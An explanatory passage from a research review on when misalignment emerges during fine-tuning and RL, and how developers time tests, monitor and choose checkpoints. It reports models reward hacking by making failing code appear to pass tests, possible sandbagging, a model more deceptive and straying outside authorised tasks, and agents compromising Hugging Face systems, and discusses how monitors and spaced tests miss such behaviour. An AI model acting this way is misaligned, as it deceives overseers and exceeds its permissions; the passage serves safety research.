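Thresholding does not seem to explain everything. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, Schreiber and Goldstein plotted the average score, and the gap between the insecure and secure versions stayed near zero until step 8, then widened sharply. They also found that average scores and threshold counts agreed on which runs were misaligned in all 23 cases, though this is not evidence about timing. Rao and colleagues add that alignment has no smooth, calibrated scale. An average of a judge's scores may still jump because the judge treats a small change in wording as a large change in character.

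### What the loss leaves out

Theories of double descent predict the average loss on data like the training data. Whether these predictions help forecast behaviour depends on how closely behaviour tracks that loss, and the evidence on this conflicts.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell, roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss, with some fluctuations. When they varied the learning-rate schedule on one dataset, they found no runs that reached the same loss with clearly better alignment. But Schreiber and Goldstein found an average correlation of only 0.07 between progress on insecure code and scores on their alignment test. Most datasets in the first study consisted of bad advice, which is closer to general misbehaviour than insecure code is.

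Even a close relationship within one dataset would not make the loss an alarm, because loss also falls in harmless fine-tuning.

The linear theory can show how a behaviour might change after the loss has almost finished falling. Take a model with two directions to learn, one with an eigenvalue of 1 and the other with an eigenvalue of 0.05, and suppose that answers to unrelated questions depend only on the second. With equal weights to learn in both directions and no label noise, gradient flow gives:

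| Time t | Share of the loss removed | Share of the shift on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 5% |
| 3 | 96% | 14% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 63% |
| 60 | 99.99% | 95% |

Most of the shift happens during the last 4% of the fall in loss. This resembles the runs in which models learned the task first and became misaligned later. Forecasting the shift would require knowing beforehand which direction carries the behaviour and how quickly the model learns it. The linear theory also predicts a smooth shift, so it would not explain a genuine jump.

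### When the model's actions change its data

The formulas for linear regression and random features assume a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards for its own attempts, so the data change whenever its behaviour does.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to reward hack, or earn the reward without doing the work, for example by making a failing program appear to pass its tests. When it learned to do this, its scores on several unrelated measures of misalignment also rose sharply.

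A simple model shows why reward hacking can take off suddenly. Suppose that a cheat always earns a reward of 1, that honest attempts earn nothing, and that a single weight w controls the probability of cheating through p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If training follows the slope of the expected reward, then

rate of change of p = p²(1 − p)²

The cheating rate takes about 905 units of time to rise from 0.1% to 1%, but only 108 to rise from 1% to 50%. The developer could in principle forecast the jump from the current rate p, since the wait is close to 1/p when p is small. But measuring a rate of 0.1% to within about a third takes some 10,000 attempts, and the developer has to know which cheat to look for. The data's initial spectrum reveals neither the rate nor which cheat to look for.

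Reward cannot reveal the wider misalignment either. When the Anthropic researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but the misalignment mostly did not spread to other behaviour. Two runs with similar reward curves can therefore produce models that behave very differently elsewhere.

### Has anyone foreseen such a shift?

No published study appears to have used random matrix theory to forecast a safety-relevant shift. Hennick and Corlouer came closest with a measure called spectral heat capacity, which spiked around emergent misalignment, but they already knew to expect the misalignment in that run.

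In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits during fine-tuning, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to each trait. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activity had moved along each direction.

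One combination of the traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation in this movement, well above what random drift would produce. This gave the spectrum a clear outlier, but the outlier's size was not enough to identify dangerous runs. Two fine-tuned Llama models had moved equally far along the main direction, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The two models could be distinguished by using all seven measurements together.

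The full monitor was accurate on 468 checkpoints from datasets that Nghiem and colleagues had not used for calibration, missing 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raising a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. However, it gave almost no advance notice. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the change in behaviour in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. The monitor therefore detects shifts rather than forecasting them, though it needs less computation than repeatedly generating and judging answers. It may need recalibration for a new architecture or training method.

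Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity from before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would later answer badly. The predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores between questions. But they needed the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions to fit the predictor, so a developer could not use the method in this form before fine-tuning.

The clearest forecasts so far come from reading the fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a fault such as deception or flattery. They collected more than 5,000 of these questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, and tested their forecasts on stronger models and different datasets from those used to build the method.

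Leading language models made poor forecasts when asked directly. The best forecasts came from a logistic regression that estimates the probability of a fault from four numbers: how often the fault appeared in earlier runs, how often the model already shows it, how strongly the dataset encourages it, and how strongly the dataset encourages whichever fault it encourages most. A language model provides the last two by rating the dataset.

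Given one case where the fault increased and one where it did not, this method ranks them correctly 80% of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for always predicting 22%, the approximate share of test cases in which the fault increased. The improvement is useful but modest, and the outcomes were measured with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the method's ratings to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the models usually did better on such questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. The forecasts also concern only the finished model, so they don't predict the training step at which a fault will appear.

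## How should developers time tests and choose checkpoints?

A forecast of a bad stretch is useful only if it changes what a developer does. It could change when the developer stops a run, which checkpoint they release, and when they carry out costly safety tests. It could also show how long a test result will stay valid as training continues, and whether staff can safely use an unfinished model. Simpler measures help with all of these decisions, so a forecast has to improve on those measures.

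### How often do regular tests miss a bad stretch?

Suppose that a developer tests a model every s steps, and that the model behaves badly for w steps, where w is smaller than s. If the bad stretch is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, the chance that a test falls inside it is w/s. For a bad stretch of 200 steps in a run of 100,000 steps, this gives:

| Steps between tests | Tests in the run | Chance that a test falls in the bad stretch |
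|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% |
| 500 | 200 | 40% |
| 200 | 500 | 100% |

A test inside the bad stretch can still miss the problem. If the model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of prompts, a test with n prompts produces at least one harmful answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the problem appears in 1% of responses, a test with 100 prompts has a 63% chance of detecting it, and testing every 1,000 steps would catch it only 13% of the time. Using 300 prompts would raise each test's chance of detection to 95%, but the overall chance would still be below 20%.

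For a fixed number of prompts, small, frequent tests are therefore better. A developer with 10,000 prompts would have a 13% chance of seeing a harmful answer from the bad stretch by using 100 prompts every 1,000 steps, and an 18% chance by using 20 every 200 steps. Testing even more often wouldn't raise the chance further, because about 20 prompts would still fall in the bad stretch. Small tests only work, though, if harmful answers are rare enough at healthy checkpoints that a single one justifies a closer look.

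A clean result is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If none of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer, the true rate could still be about 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.)

### What would a forecast save?

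Suppose a forecast gives the start of the same 200-step bad stretch to within 1,000 steps either way, with 95% confidence. Ten tests, 200 steps apart, cover that range, whereas covering the whole run takes 500. In general, a forecast with an error of ±e steps divides the number of tests needed in a run of L steps by L/(2e). Even with an error of ±6,000 steps, like that of the entropy-based forecasts of grokking in small networks, developers would need only 60 tests.

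Forecasting reduces the number of prompts needed by just as much. With 100 prompts in each of the ten tests, the developer would have a 60% chance of seeing a harmful answer from the bad stretch. Spreading ten times as many prompts evenly over the run would give only an 18% chance. The developer should still run some regular tests, because one such forecast in twenty will be wrong and a forecast covers only the behaviour it was made for.

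How much a false alarm matters depends on how the developer responds to it. The trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues had error rates of about 2% on both dangerous and safe checkpoints. If 100 of 10,000 checkpoints were dangerous, it would raise about 98 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Only a third of the alarms would be correct, but a developer who ran a full test after each alarm would find 98% of the dangerous checkpoints by testing 3% of the total. This makes the monitor worth using, provided its error rates hold for the planned run.

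Pausing the run after every alarm would be much more expensive than running further tests. If one alarm in three is correct, a developer pauses three times for each real problem, so pausing is worthwhile only if preventing the problem is worth more than three pauses. The linear-model alarm for grokking goes off in half of all quiet runs, so a two-week pause each time would delay quiet runs by a week on average. An unreliable alarm is therefore better used to trigger further tests than to stop training.

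### Should tests become more frequent during a run?

In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) proposed testing more often as a run uses more compute. Training would stop automatically if the tests showed a discontinuity, or if early results suggested that the model would far exceed existing ones. The argument for this is that a missed change does more harm in a more capable model.

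Frequent testing also produces more false reports of discontinuities. If each of 100 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false report, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Keeping that chance at 5% for the whole run means allowing only about 0.05% per test, which requires larger tests. Hillebrandt suggests a statistical correction based on randomisation, but a system that stops training automatically would still need to distinguish a real change from an artefact of scoring.

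Behaviour can also change early in a run. In the insecure-code runs described earlier, one model became misaligned soon after step 8 of 40, so testing mostly near the end would have found the problem late. It makes more sense to test more often after any change that could alter behaviour, such as new data, a new reward or access to new tools, and then to space the tests out if behaviour stays the same.

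Widely spaced tests would be enough if safety changed smoothly during training. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of how well safety training survives harmless fine-tuning, found that robustness declined smoothly as the learning rate rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. But it tested each model only after training had converged, so the result is weak evidence about how safety changes during training.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) uses a more suitable design, scoring models at successive steps of harmless fine-tuning. Some runs last 1,000 steps, to check whether the loss of safety persists. One of its measures counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a model that stopped apologising but still refused in other words could seem to have changed abruptly. The study therefore also uses a second model to judge how harmful the answers are, which is a sensible precaution for any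 developer who tests this often.

### Does picking the best checkpoint help?

Developers can easily see differences between checkpoints but find them hard to exploit. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) covers 75 runs that fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and common-sense questions, saving a checkpoint every 25 steps. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

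Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave an accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last one. In 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing by accuracy on about 300 held-out questions beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points, but beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. The results were similar in 12 new runs on common-sense questions, for which the method was fixed before training.

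Choosing a checkpoint is difficult in part because the best score in a group usually reflects some luck. Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

They measured accuracy, but the same problem would affect a choice based on safety scores. Suppose ten checkpoints all give harmful answers to 5% of prompts, and the developer tests each one on a different set of 200 prompts. The safest-looking checkpoint will show a rate of about 2.8% on average, although it is no safer than the rest. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this effect, because the checkpoints will make many of the same mistakes. The developer should still test the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts before reporting its score.

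In short fine-tuning runs, then, forecasting which checkpoint will have the best ordinary accuracy would add little over keeping the last one. But stopping early can matter for safety. It avoided misalignment in several of the insecure-code runs, where developers looking only at the loss would have had no reason to stop. Developers should therefore measure safety as well as task performance to decide when to stop.

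Loss can also fall during safety training when the model has learned little from it. *Misleading Endpoints* (Chen, 2024) discusses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better answer in each pair. Before the model began to overfit, the share of pairs it ranked wrongly fell only from about 40% to 37%, even though the loss decreased on most of the data. DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. To know whether the model now prefers safe answers, a developer has to measure that directly.

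Chen gives a second reason for distrusting the loss. BERT-type language models develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their linguistic abilities improve. When researchers suppressed this representation, the loss fell faster but linguistic ability was worse in the long term, so a developer who compared early checkpoints by loss would have kept the worse run.

### Averaging and learning-rate decay

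A developer can average the weights of several checkpoints instead of choosing one. Izmailov and colleagues found in 2018 that averaging weights from a single run improved performance on new data, and Wortsman and colleagues found in 2022 that averaging several fine-tuned models improved accuracy. Unlike an ensemble, the averaged model takes no more compute to run than any one of its members.

In the simple valley described earlier, averaging checkpoints can remove most of the extra loss caused by drift. If one of five checkpoints has drifted up the side of the valley, the average of the five has drifted only a fifth as far, and its extra loss is only 4% as large. If two have drifted equally far in the same direction, the average has 16% of the extra loss of either one. Behaviour need not follow the loss, however, so even a small remaining drift could matter for safety.

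Lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run has a similar effect to averaging checkpoints because it weakens the SGD noise. Reducing the rate tenfold eventually cuts the variance of the weights to a tenth, as does averaging ten checkpoints if their fluctuations are independent. Both methods suppress random movement around a solution, but they would not undo a lasting shift, such as emergent misalignment, in which all later checkpoints have moved in the same direction.

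Averaging checkpoints and lowering the learning rate both produce weights that no earlier test has covered. A developer who tests five checkpoints and releases their average has not tested the released model, and a safety result from before the learning rate fell may no longer hold afterwards. Whichever method developers use, they therefore need to run full tests on the exact model they will release.

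### Can a result from one checkpoint be carried over to another?

Large developers already test several checkpoints, which they often call snapshots. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it generally tests multiple snapshots during training and bases its final judgement of risk on the capabilities of the release candidate and the trends leading up to it.

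Some of the most expensive tests used an earlier model. Experts who probed the model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons generally worked with a snapshot that Anthropic calls "earlier (but representative)", trained without the usual safeguards. Automated tests for help with novel weapons used the final version. (A summary in the same card states that all the tests in the section used the final snapshot, which doesn't match this more detailed account.)

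Using an earlier snapshot is reasonable when a human study takes weeks and training has to continue, but it assumes that nothing important changes between that snapshot and the later one. A developer can check this by running the same quick automated tests on both, and repeat the human study if the results differ. A reliable forecast would be particularly useful because it could indicate beforehand how many more steps the developer can train before the study's results no longer apply.

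Comparing snapshots can also reveal deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Anthropic's account of such a check in *Claude Opus 4.6*. A model graded 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a version without safeguards, and researchers then read the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. They also checked by hand where scores had fallen sharply between earlier and later checkpoints. This comes close to a search for bad stretches of training, but it detects them after they have happened.

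### When may staff use an unfinished model?

Testing the release candidate comes too late to prevent harm during development. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A period of bad behaviour during development can therefore matter even if the final model behaves well.

According to Claude Mythos Preview's 2026 system card, early indications in training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before making an early version widely available to staff. The decision rested on an informal forecast of how capable the model would be, not of when its behaviour would change.

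Tests before internal use can miss problems that appear only in long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and restored limited access. Frequent testing would not have helped if none of the tests covered the behaviour.

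After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra models must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

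Continuous monitoring avoids the gaps between tests. OpenAI's system checks the model's internal activity at every generated token and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. In reinforcement learning, this approach can catch bad behaviour however briefly it lasts, but only if the behaviour appears in the training tasks and the monitor recognises it. Monitoring could still miss a model that would behave badly only in a different setting, so developers also need separate tests.

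Even with these measures, a model can fail late. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standard. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Testing caught the problem before release, but an accurate forecast might have saved some of the training cost. But failure at the end of training doesn't show that the problem was temporary. Without tests of earlier checkpoints, a developer cannot tell whether to go back to one of them, continue training or change the training method.

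### What do the rules require?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for any model that reaches the High capability threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. To apply the Critical rule in time, OpenAI has to know during training that a model is approaching the threshold. With Astra, the company strengthened safeguards when preliminary evidence suggested that the model might be Critical, before making a final judgement.

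Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to defining trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life, based on criteria such as time, training compute or stage of development. Developers choose the exact spacing, so they can comply with the Code and still miss a short period of bad behaviour.

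The Code also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier. That forecast is about future models rather than steps within a single run. None of these procedures relies on random matrix theory or any other forecast of when behaviour will shift during training. A developer could add such a forecast by setting an extra trigger point at the earliest step in its range, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged.
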